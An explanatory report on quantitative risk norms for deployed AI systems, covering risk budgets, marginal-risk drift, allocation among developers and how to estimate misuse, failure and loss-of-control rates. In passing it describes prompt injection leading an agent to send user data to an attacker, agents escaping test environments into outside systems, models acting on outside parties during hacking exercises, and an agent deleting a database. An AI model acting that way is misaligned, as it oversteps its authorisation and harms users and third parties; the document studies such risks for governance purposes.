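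Whether such an excess matters depends on its cause. Air traffic agencies deliberately let operational errors use the part of the vertical collision target that equipment risk leaves unused, and total harm stays within the target. In the AI example, the excess could mean that someone added a contaminated dataset, and the low hardware risk would hide the excess in the total. Separate limits are therefore useful for detecting problems even when the total is acceptable.

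Nobody can observe the three risks directly, so CENTRY estimates them from the system's inputs and behaviour, without access to its inner workings. It predicts the system's behaviour, measures how far the real behaviour differs, and updates its estimate of which component is responsible. It can then restrict a dataset, the computing power or the model. The goal is to keep all three parts within their limits over a chosen period with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted chance of a violation. The same δ allows more risk over time when the period is shorter. If δ is 5% for each month and the months are independent, the chance of at least one violation in a year is 46%.

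Banerjee and Raju prove several guarantees that depend on assumptions such as well-calibrated estimates and the availability of effective interventions. The split is partly a convention. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose because its data contained an error and the model failed to notice. Better data or a better model would have prevented the harm, so the share that belongs to each can't be measured. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge this and assign such interactions according to the chosen rating procedure. They add that the total can be considered safe only if the budget also covers any error in the split.

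Dividing risk by component may help an engineer find a fault, but it gives little information about who gets hurt or how badly. A medical error and a cyberattack could both count against the model's share. A developer that wanted to limit each would still need a separate share for each incident type.

### Risk that builds up across domains, releases and companies

According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers generally judge whether each risk is acceptable separately, and their frameworks often contain no criteria for judging the combined risk. A company could stay just below its thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation without considering whether the three risks together are too high. Adding a fourth domain would increase the total permitted risk, as adding a catastrophic failure condition does for an aircraft.

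Ziosi and colleagues also find it unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. The car standard ISO 21448 offers a workable answer. It requires the total risk to be acceptable and forbids unreasonable risk in any known scenario. This approach is harder to apply to AI because the harms range from financial loss to deaths and discrimination, and some are hard to measure.

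Many developers avoid setting a total acceptable risk by judging marginal risk, the amount a model adds to a baseline such as human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's. This resembles GAMAB, the rail principle that a new system should be at least as good as an existing one, except that the baseline can get worse with every release. If each new model may be 10% riskier than the last one on the market, the permitted risk roughly triples after 12 releases. Ziosi and colleagues cite a description of this as a "boiling frog" problem, because nobody notices the slow increase.

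Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed the company to lower its own requirements if another company released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Stelling and colleagues found a similar clause at OpenAI. The reasoning is correct for a single decision, since a criminal who can already get help elsewhere gains little from a second model. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

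A fixed limit on total harm would reveal such a drift, but only if it covered more than one company. If ten developers each keep to 0.01 catastrophes a year, the public faces 0.1 a year, or one every ten years on average.

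## A worked risk norm for a deployed AI system

To write a quantitative risk norm for an AI system, a developer or regulator has to choose an exposure unit, severity classes and incident types, and then divide the limit for each class among the incident types. The example here is an imaginary company whose model answers questions and also works as an agent, carrying out computer tasks by itself. The company's limits, shares and rates are all invented, and none is an estimate of real risk.

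### A year, an agent-hour or a million conversations

The company could count harm per year of deployment, per agent-hour (one hour of work by one agent) or per million conversations. Suppose it accepts 10⁻⁴ catastrophes a year, or one in 10,000 years. In the first year, its agents work 100 million hours and users have 10 billion conversations. The same limit is 10⁻¹² catastrophes per agent-hour or 10⁻⁸ per million conversations. By the third year, agent-hours have grown fiftyfold and conversations have tripled.

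| Exposure unit | Limit (invented) | Catastrophes allowed in year 1 | Catastrophes allowed in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of deployment | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Agent-hour | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻³ |
| Million conversations | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

Under the limit per agent-hour, the company could cause a catastrophe every 200 years and still comply.

Something similar has happened with satellites. US guidelines let a satellite fall back to Earth uncontrolled if the risk of a casualty is below one in 10,000. The FAA's *Risks Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Large Constellations* considers a SpaceX constellation with up to 6,000 satellites re-entering each year. Each would meet the limit, with a risk of about one in 16,000, but together they would cause an expected 0.38 casualties a year. According to the *Report on Mega-Constellations to the Government of Canada*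 (2021), the original Starlink satellites also met the limit individually, and the overall risk came to light only after the US regulator had approved them. SpaceX now intends its satellites to burn up completely.

Risk may not grow in proportion to any one measure of use. Pardini and Anselmo (2026) found that uncontrolled re-entries from orbit increased sevenfold between 2019 and 2024, while the re-entering mass tripled and the chance of a casualty on the ground rose three- to fourfold. For the AI company, deaths from bad medical advice probably grow with the number of conversations, and accidents caused by agents with the number of hours they run. Biological attacks depend more on how many people want to commit them. A yearly limit is therefore safest for the total, and engineers can convert it into a rate per hour or per conversation whenever use changes.

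*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al.) also suggests a 12-month period, because that fits the business cycle. It notes that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so the harm could fall outside the period. The company could instead count an attack against the year in which the model helped the attacker, but it would then have to wait years for a final count.

### Severity classes in deaths and money

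A limit that covers both deaths and financial damage implies an exchange rate between them. One death counts the same as $10 million of damage under the xAI threshold that Stelling and colleagues quote, and as $20 million under California's. The example uses xAI's figures for the worst class and makes each lower class one tenth as severe as the class above it.

| Class | Deaths | Or damage | Incidents allowed per year (invented) |
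|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 1 to 10 | $10 million to $100 million | 1 |
| Major | 11 to 100 | $100 million to $1 billion | 10⁻² |
| Catastrophic | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | 10⁻⁴ |

If an incident's deaths and damage fall into different classes, the incident goes into the higher one. The lower classes also cover frequent small incidents, which California's threshold excludes.

Repeated failures are harder to count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) asks whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Suppose the model recommends a wrong dose, and 150 people die in separate cases before the company corrects it. Under the example norm, all the harm from one uncorrected fault counts as a single incident, so these deaths are one catastrophic incident. If each death counted separately, the strictest limit would never apply to this kind of fault, or to a faulty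 software update to a fleet of cars.

The three classes in this norm cover only deaths and financial losses. The OECD's definition of an AI incident, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), also includes violations of human rights and harm to communities. A full norm would need other classes to cover incidents such as a wrongful arrest.

### Incident types that do not overlap

Existing classifications sort incidents by either cause or harm, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. A risk norm needs both, with causes as the rows of a table and harms as the columns. To put each incident in one row only, the company asks three questions in order and stops at the first "yes".

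1. Did a person use or hijack the system in order to do harm? If so, the incident is misuse. It is biological misuse if the harm came from a disease or toxin, cyber misuse if it came from an attack on computers, and other misuse in cases such as fraud.
2. Did the system act against its operators' intentions in a way they could not stop before the harm occurred? If so, it is loss of control.
3. Did an agent make a mistake while working in a critical system, such as a power grid or a hospital? If so, it is an agent failure in a critical system.

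Any other mistake by the model is a harmful error. The "other" category covers all remaining incidents, such as two companies' trading agents that each work as intended but crash a market together.

Incidents involving a hijacked agent are hard to classify. An attacker might hide instructions on a web page that make an agent reading it send its user's private data to the attacker. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) lists this technique, called prompt injection, under misuse. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* traces such an incident to both the malicious page and poor filtering of what the agent reads. In the example, the incident counts as cyber misuse because somebody intended the harm, and it would still count as cyber misuse if the agent were running a power station. The company can still record the poor filtering as a cause to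 fix without counting the incident twice.

Suppose a user carelessly gives an agent access to all of a firm's files, and it deletes the customer database while tidying up. Nobody intended harm and the firm could have stopped the agent, so this is a harmful error, or an agent failure if the firm is a hospital. If the developer blamed the user and left such incidents out, it would omit what seems to be the usual kind, those without an attacker. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 72 agent incidents from real use, of which 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injection. The most common causes were a wrong target and unchecked authority.

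Whether an incident counts as a failure or a loss of control can change as investigators learn more. *Deviant Machines* (2026) discusses four incidents in which Anthropic's models affected outside parties during hacking exercises. In July 2026, Anthropic called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software around a model), partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief. The explanation changed within six weeks, but nobody revised the finding that the models had carried out the actions. A norm should therefore sort incidents by what the system did and whether anyone could stop it, because the system's reasons may stay in dispute.

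Some incidents combine several types. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) classifies attacks on agents by first establishing whether the evidence shows one attack or several, then giving each attack a single primary class. The company can classify incidents the same way. If an agent escapes its operators' control and sells passwords to a criminal, who uses them to shut down a hospital, the shutdown is cyber misuse. If the agent also disrupts a bank on its own, that is a separate loss-of-control incident.

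### The table and one severity class

The company now divides each limit among the incident types.

| Incident type | Serious (invented share) | Major (invented share) | Catastrophic (invented share) | Catastrophic incidents allowed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 2% | 10% | 40% | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Cyber misuse | 18% | 30% | 20% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Other misuse | 25% | 15% | From reserve | From reserve |
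| Harmful errors | 35% | 10% | 1% | 10⁻⁶ |
| Agent failures in critical systems | 8% | 15% | 4% | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Loss of control | 2% | 10% | 25% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Other incidents and reserve | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10⁻⁴ |

The shares differ between classes because the company expects errors to cause many small incidents, and biological attacks to cause a few very large ones. In the catastrophic class, the two kinds of failure together get 5%. The 10% reserve has to cover other misuse, unlisted incidents and estimation errors, although separate reserves would be safer.

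The company chose these shares by judgement. It could instead start from the least-cost rule and add limits for each exposed group.

### From a share to a safeguard

Suppose ten groups a year seriously attempt a biological attack with the model's help. If the model had no safeguards, each attempt would have a 1% chance of success, and every success would kill more than 100 people. The expected number of attacks would be

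10 × 0.01 = 0.1 per year.

The share for biological misuse is 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, so the safeguards may fail in at most

4 × 10⁻⁵ / 0.1 = 4 × 10⁻⁴

of attempts, or one in 2,500. On the scale for industrial safety functions, that is SIL 3. Two barriers that each fail 2% of the time, such as training the model to refuse and a separate monitor, would be enough if they failed independently. If attempts rose to 100 a year, the limit would tighten to one in 25,000.

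The requirement applies to a whole attempt, which can include many requests. If an attempt consists of 100 requests, each with the same independent chance of getting around the safeguards, that chance may be at most about 4 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 250,000. A developer who tested single requests against the figure of one in 2,500 would accept safeguards a hundred times too weak.

### All harm, or only added harm

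The calculation assumes that no attack could succeed without the model. Suppose each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success using only textbooks and search engines. Ten attempts a year would then lead to 0.02 successful attacks a year, even with perfect safeguards. If the budget counts every attack in which the attacker used the model for any purpose, even translating an email, the total is 500 times the company's share, and the company cannot prevent this.

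Counting only added harm avoids this problem. An unguarded model raises an attempt's chance of success by 0.8 percentage points, from 0.2% to 1%, which adds 0.08 attacks a year. This allows the safeguards to fail in one attempt in 2,000, but that limit depends heavily on what the company assumes attackers could use instead of the model.

| What the attacker could use instead | Chance of success without this model (invented) | Added by this model if unguarded | Safeguards may fail in |
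|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0% | 1% | 1 attempt in 2,500 |
| Textbooks and search engines | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1 in 2,000 |
| A rival's slightly weaker model, unguarded | 0.9% | 0.1% | 1 in 250 |
| A rival's equally good model, unguarded | 1% | 0% | Every attempt |

In the last row, each company can report that it adds no risk because the other already poses the same risk. So neither needs safeguards, and the public faces 0.1 attacks a year, 2,500 times the share allotted to biological misuse.

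This result is an extreme case of the upward drift that comes from comparing each model with those already on the market. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that this drift could easily become exponential. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about whether to compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

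The companies argue that one more unguarded model adds little risk. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), this holds for misuse only if attackers know about the rival model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely to be met, because models can have complementary strengths.

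The argument is weaker still for errors and loss of control. When a second company also lowers its standards, bad health advice reaches and harms more users. If one model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, a second such model could double the chance. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that loss of control has no baseline without AI, so all of it is added harm.

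Added risk can also look small when the total is very high. A comment on *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of three developers who each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 96% with any two of them and 99.2% with all three, so each can say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points.

Courts have dealt with a similar excuse. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five liable. A regulator could likewise count an attack once and divide it among the companies whose models would each have been enough for it.

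For misuse, the most workable choice is to measure added harm against a fixed date, such as the technology available in 2023. The limit then doesn't loosen whenever a rival releases something dangerous. But conditions in 2023 become harder to imagine every year, so the company must rely more on judgement about what attackers could have done without AI. Koessler and colleagues add that the increase should be expressed as an absolute number, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

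### Limits per model, per company and for society

The limit of 10⁻⁴ catastrophes a year could apply to one model, to everything one company deploys or to all AI systems together. Suppose ten developers each have three models, and their risks add together.

| Who gets the limit of 10⁻⁴ | Catastrophes allowed per year (invented) | One every |
|---|---|---|
| Each model | 3 × 10⁻³ | 330 years |
| Each company | 10⁻³ | 1,000 years |
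| All developers together | 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 years |

A limit per model is the easiest to check before release, but a company can triple its allowed risk by releasing three models instead of one. Limits per satellite have the same problem. *A simplified engineering algorithm for collision risk assessment and classification* (2026) proposes reviewing the whole constellation when a satellite's own risk is low but the collective risk is high. The operator would then have to reduce the risk from each satellite or accept a cap on their total risk.

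Under a limit per company, releasing more models doesn't give a company a larger risk allowance, but the total still grows with the number of companies. This kind of limit also requires deciding who is responsible for each incident. If a hospital adapts a developer's model and connects it to drug pumps, a fatal overdose could count against the hospital, the developer or the firm that supplied the connection. Ziosi and colleagues find that such roles are blurred in AI and that there is little practical guidance on how to separate them. The European train system dealt with this by fixing each supplier's share in advance.

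Only a limit for society controls the risk that the public faces. If the regulator divides it equally, each of the ten developers gets 10⁻⁵ catastrophes a year, including 4 × 10⁻⁶ for biological misuse. How much stricter the safeguards must be depends on how attackers behave. If the ten groups spread out and each tries one company's model, each company faces one attempt a year, and its safeguards may still fail in up to one attempt in 2,500. If every group tries all ten models, each company faces ten attempts a year, and its safeguards may fail in no more than one attempt in 25,000. This requirement is ten times stricter because a persistent attacker needs only one of the ten companies' safeguards to fail.

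### Dividing a national total

Equal shares are simple and leave little to argue about. But a start-up with 10,000 users gets the same share as a company with a billion, and each new developer shrinks everyone else's share. A developer could also double its allowance by splitting into two firms, unless the regulator treats firms with the same owner as one.

The regulator could instead divide the total in proportion to use. This suits harmful errors, which increase with the number of users. But it rewards growth and makes it hard for newcomers to expand, and a company could inflate its agent-hours by running agents on pointless work. Dividing in proportion to present risk, as in the ARINC method, would give the largest share to the most dangerous developer.

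Another option is to let companies trade risk allowances. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes tradable allowances for the computing power used to run AI models, to encourage efficiency. It distinguishes a cap, which fixes the total, from a credit scheme, which gives every company a baseline and lets the total rise as the industry grows. Under a cap on risk, developers that could cheaply make their systems safer would sell allowances to those that couldn't. The objection is that a regulator can measure computing power but can only estimate the chance of a catastrophe, so the company with the most optimistic estimates would have the most allowances to sell.

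*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes charging developers for risk instead of rationing it. Developers would have to buy government insurance against catastrophes that no private insurer could pay for, and riskier developers would pay more. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risks in a survey designed to reward honest answers, and the fees could help fund safety research. Trout argues that this would make good use of what developers know and show them which risks to reduce. But a fee doesn't limit the total risk, and a rich company could pay it and take the risk anyway.

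A regulator could also approve systems one at a time until their combined risk reaches the total. This keeps the total fixed, but it favors whoever applies first, so companies might rush. Shares that expire every year, with some set aside for newcomers, would reduce the rush. The regulator would also have to refuse exemptions. *Unnecessary risks created by uncontrolled rocket reentries* (2022) reports that governments often ignore or waive the one in 10,000 limit when complying seems too expensive.

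Any of these rules needs a definition of "national". The total could cover harm that a country's companies cause anywhere, or harm that its people suffer, whoever causes it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit may need to cover the whole world, because companies offer their models globally. If ten countries each allowed their own companies 10⁻⁴ catastrophes a year, the world would face 10⁻³ a year. The people at risk may also live outside the country that allows the risk. Falling rocket parts, for example, disproportionately endanger countries in the Global South that didn't launch the rockets.

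Different rows of the table need different rules. Shares based on use make sense for harmful errors. For biological misuse, attackers can choose the developer with the weakest safeguards, so a small developer needs protection as strong as a large one's. The regulator could therefore set the same maximum failure probability for every developer. Loss of control may depend more on what a model can do than on how many people use it, which is a reason not to give a developer a looser limit just because it has more customers.

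## How well misuse, failure and loss-of-control rates can be estimated

The example risk norm used invented rates. A developer that adopted such a norm would have to estimate real ones, and a regulator would have to check those estimates before it could enforce a share of the total risk. Both tasks are easiest for failures, because they are common and nobody is trying to cause them. Misuse is harder because attackers hide and adapt. For loss of control, there is no past catastrophe from which to calculate a rate.

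### From a test score to a rate of harm

*Scalable Delphi* (2026), a study of using language models to estimate risks, counts AI-assisted cyber attacks among the most developed areas of AI risk modelling. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (December 2025) describes a six-step method that researchers have applied to such attacks.

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack.
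2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Pick a benchmark, meaning a standard set of test tasks, that indicates how much an AI model could help.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
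6. Draw many random values from the experts' ranges and multiply them, to get a range for the total harm.

The fifth step is meant to supply the missing link between a test score and a rate of harm in Campos and colleagues' risk budget. That link is expert judgement, because nobody has data connecting the two.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. In the one they describe most fully, criminal groups of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, copy their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. Without AI, the annual damage is

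10 groups × 200 attacks each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = $102 million.

The 6.4% is itself the product of the estimated chances of success at each stage of the attack, since a group has to succeed at every one. These include 60% for getting into the network, 50% for running malicious code there and 70% for gaining administrator privileges. As a check, Murray and colleagues calculate the criminals' earnings and find the result plausible, at about $210,000 a year for each member before costs.

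Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, Cybench (hacking exercises) and BountyBench (real software flaws). They approached 43 security experts, of whom nine agreed to take part. For each factor and difficulty level, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts then discussed their answers and revised them. This one scenario required 50 such estimates from each expert, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers asked a language model to play five security specialists.

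The language model also estimated the ransomware scenario. The table gives its most likely values, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

| | No useful AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Damage per year | $102 million | $103 million ($8.8 million to $1.75 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

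The first damage figure is a product of best guesses, while the second is the most likely value in a very lopsided range, whose average is higher. So although the two figures are almost equal, this doesn't mean that AI made no difference.

### What the ransomware estimate can support

The high end of the range for the AI of October 2025 is about 200 times the low end. If a regulator limited the damage from this kind of attack to $200 million a year, the low end would be 1/23 of the limit and the high end nearly nine times the limit, so the regulator could not tell whether anyone had exceeded it.

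The result also depends on who makes the estimates. The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and in some comparisons the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the language model's. The human experts were also sometimes inconsistent. One gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline.

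According to the estimates, the AI of October 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's explanation was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues found that the model had narrowed the original ranges and cut off their high ends, which lowers the average even if AI has no effect on the risk.

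Some of what the calculation leaves out would raise the total and some would lower it. The calculation assumes that attackers can use an AI model's full capabilities, without safeguards, and that defenders don't respond. It also handles rare, extremely costly attacks poorly, because the experts estimated averages. Data on unsuccessful attacks are scarce, since criminals rarely publish their failures and companies often don't disclose attacks.

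Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The estimates are more useful for comparisons, such as which stage of an attack AI helps with most. An error that affects every stage equally would not change that ranking, but it would make a limit on total damage useless.

Biological attacks are rarer, so there is even less data to estimate their rate from. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that the lack of recent attacks at least puts an upper bound on the rate, but the bound is high. Twenty years without an attack would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below 0.15 a year, which is 3,750 times the share for catastrophic biological misuse in the worked norm.

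### A network that updates its estimates

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to track whether the risk is approaching a limit. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows link each variable to the variables it influences, with a table of probabilities for each variable. When new evidence changes one probability, software recalculates the others. Murray and colleagues also use such networks, mainly to combine their experts' estimates.

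Jackson and colleagues sketch a network for phishing in which the chance that an employee opens a malicious email depends on how well AI writes and how well the company's filter works. The sketch is only an illustration, but they cite research that could supply some of the numbers. In one experiment, 54% of people clicked on links in emails that an AI system had researched and written, about the same as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails.

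Suppose that AI writes 30% of phishing emails, and that a company's filter misses 20% of those and 10% of the rest. The chance that a given phishing email gets a click is

0.3 × 0.2 × 0.54 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.12 = 4.1%.

If AI's share of the emails rises to 60%, the chance rises to 7.0%. The network can also estimate the likely cause of an outcome. In the first case, where AI wrote 30% of the emails sent, an email that got a click has a 79% chance of being AI-written. An analyst can use the network to estimate the effect of a defence too. In the same experiment, a language model detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. If the company's new filter did as well on every kind of email, the chance would fall from 7.0% to 1.0%.

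When data are thin, an analyst can treat an expert's opinion as if it were a number of observed cases. If an expert thinks the filter misses 10% of emails and the analyst gives this opinion the weight of 20 cases, it counts as two misses in 20. If a trial then finds six misses in 30, the combined estimate is 8/50, or 16%. If the analyst had given the opinion the weight of 200 cases, the estimate would be 11%. So when data are limited, the result depends on how much the analyst trusts the expert.

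Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to turn AI test results into probabilities. There are also no data for checking a network's estimate of an intolerable risk. Somebody has to keep revising the diagram as attackers change their methods. Some of the available figures come from security companies, which may exaggerate threats that their products address. Even a perfect network would only estimate the risk, and Jackson and colleagues think society, rather than statisticians, should decide how much risk is intolerable.

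### Attackers choose the weakest route

Attackers respond to safeguards, so reducing one kind of attack can increase another. This differs from hazards such as falling trees, which don't become more frequent when cars get better at avoiding pedestrians.

Suppose a developer has two products, a chatbot and a coding agent. Criminals make 50 serious attempts a year to misuse each one, and the safeguards fail 1% of the time, so the developer expects half a successful attack a year through each product. It then cuts the failure rate of the agent's safeguards to 0.1% and expects total successful attacks to fall from 1 a year to 0.55. But if all the criminals switch to the chatbot, it faces 100 attempts at a 1% failure rate, and the total is still 1. The chatbot, though unchanged, now causes twice as much harm as its share allows.

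If attackers always find the weakest route, the expected number of successes is

N × (the largest of p₁, p₂, … pₙ),

where N is the number of attempts and pᵢ is the chance that the safeguards on route i fail. The least-cost rule for choosing shares assumes that the rates are separate and add up. It gives the loosest limit to the route that is most expensive to guard, and that is where the attackers would go. Against attackers who can switch freely, a developer should make every route equally hard.

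Real attackers do adapt, but they don't switch so easily, because switching takes time, skill and information. Murray and colleagues report that after police disrupted the ransomware gang LockBit in 2024, the number of ransomware groups listing victims rose from 43 to 68. Another group, Cl0p, used to steal and encrypt its victims' data but now increasingly just steals it.

Attackers' adaptation can also help the defender. If safeguards halve the chance of success and half of the attackers give up as a result, successful attacks fall by three quarters. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that its calculations leave out this link between the chance of success and the number of attackers.

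A regulator would find it hard to enforce a share for misuse, because a developer may never learn of the attacks that got past its safeguards. The regulator can more easily enforce a maximum failure probability for the safeguards, by hiring people to attack them. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that testers who see only a model's outputs miss some risks, so the developer would have to give them deeper access. The regulator would also need to repeat the tests often, because new attacks may get past safeguards that stopped older ones.

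### Counting failures

Of the three kinds of incident, failures are the most like car and aircraft accidents. Nobody is trying to cause them, so fixing one product doesn't increase failures in another. Minor failures are also common enough to count, and a developer can change the design and see whether the rate falls.

To calculate a rate, an analyst needs the number of incidents, the fraction that people report, and the exposure. Public data supply only a partial count of incidents. Ziosi and colleagues point out that reporting to repositories such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor is voluntary, and that the repositories don't work together. Information on where and how much people use AI models is also limited. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some anonymised usage statistics, but researchers often have to piece together the rest from surveys and voluntary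 reports.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* lists 62 agent incidents without an attacker. If people reported between 1% and 50% of such incidents, and agents worked between 100 million and 10 billion hours in the same period, the rate could be anywhere from 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ to 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ per agent-hour, a 5,000-fold range. The reporting fractions and the hours are guesses. Trends are also hard to interpret, because a rise in reports could come from worse models, more use or people reporting a larger share of incidents.

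Statisticians can estimate the total number of incidents, including unreported ones, from two overlapping lists. If one database has 60 incidents, another has 50, and ten appear in both, the second contains a sixth of the first one's incidents. If it includes the same fraction of all incidents, the total is 50 × 6 = 300. The method requires matching entries, which is difficult when the databases describe incidents differently. The estimate is too low if both databases rely on the same news stories, because incidents that never made the news are missing from both.

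A developer could make a much better estimate from its own records. It knows how many conversations and agent-hours it has sold, and it can have specialists check a random sample. If doctors reviewed 100,000 medical conversations and found 20 dangerous errors, the rate would be 2 × 10⁻⁴ per conversation, with a 95% range of about 1.2 to 3.1 × 10⁻⁴. That estimate would be far better than any in the misuse models. The developer would still have to estimate how many of those errors hurt somebody, since it rarely finds out what users did with the advice.

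That fraction can change as models improve, because people may stop checking. If a model makes 20 dangerous errors in 100,000 conversations and users catch 90% of them, two get through. If a new version makes only 10 errors in as many conversations but users catch 60% of them, four get through, which doubles the harm.

The share of acceptable risk allotted to failures could be enforceable if the law required developers to report serious incidents and exposure, as EU rules already require makers of automated cars to report serious crashes. Outside auditors could check the sampling, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that many supposedly external assessments have been only partly independent, because the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results.

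### Why a million conversations can count as a thousand

Developers have far more data than carmakers, but the data contain less information than their volume suggests. If two drivers misjudge the same bend, they make two separate mistakes. If a million users ask the same AI model about the same drug, they may all get the same wrong dose, because copies of one model share every weakness. (Redundant software versions have a milder form of this problem.)

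Survey statisticians have a formula for data that come in similar groups:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of observations, m is the size of each group, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Take a million test conversations made up of 100 questions, each asked in 10,000 slightly different ways, with ρ at 0.1. The effective number is only about 1,000. If the model made no dangerous errors in the test, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about three in 1,000, not three in a million.

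Adding more versions of the same 100 questions would barely help. However many are added, the effective number cannot exceed 100/ρ, which is also 1,000. The developer needs different questions, preferably drawn from real use. It also has to watch for faults that appear everywhere at once, such as an update that makes the model misread a unit of measurement.

### Estimates of losing control

The available numbers for loss of control are mostly opinions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One question, which set no deadline, asked for the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 10%, and some much higher answers raised the mean to 19%.

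*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Forecasters with strong track records gave 0.38%. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments, but their views hardly converged.

Spread evenly over 78 years, these forecasts come to about 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year. Even the lower one is about twice the share for catastrophic loss of control in the worked norm, which was 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year. The comparison is loose, because that share was for one company and covered any incident with more than 100 deaths, while the forecasts are for extinction caused by all AI, whether or not anyone had lost control of it. Both forecasts also predate the agents that developers deploy today.

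In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. An analyst could treat such incidents as near misses, as carmakers treat cars that pass too close to pedestrians. A company that had five a year would stay within its share of the acceptable risk only if fewer than one in 200,000 ended in catastrophe. Crash records supply this ratio for cars, but for AI agents it has to be guessed, and guesses of one in 100 and one in ten million give risk estimates that differ by a factor of 100,000.

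### Why a frequency fits loss of control badly

A frequency is an average over many repetitions. An airline regulator can allow a certain rate of accidents per flight because flying continues after each accident and investigators learn from it. If humans permanently lost control of an AI system, there might be no later years to average over and no chance to correct the design. The risk can still be stated as a probability over a period, such as a 1% chance in ten years, but that probability is somebody's degree of belief, and nobody can check it by counting incidents.

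The risk also changes too quickly to measure. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench. By October 2025, the best result that Murray and colleagues used was 55%. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar change in real attacks during 2025. In one campaign, a criminal with limited skills directed an AI agent to extort 17 organisations. By November, Anthropic had reported an espionage campaign in which AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

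Experts may need a month of part-time work to estimate the factors for a single scenario, and a new AI model can appear before they finish. Experience with the old model is weak evidence about the new one, especially if the danger comes from abilities the old one lacked. Carmakers face the same problem after a software update, but an update rarely makes a car much more capable.

Developers are turning to safety cases instead. By late 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to include them in their research and governance, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. In September 2026, OpenAI was working on a framework for them. Developers don't need a past rate to make a safety case, because it is based on evidence about the system and its safeguards. For instance, they might argue that an agent can't reach the internet, that monitors would notice if it did, and that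 staff could then shut it down.

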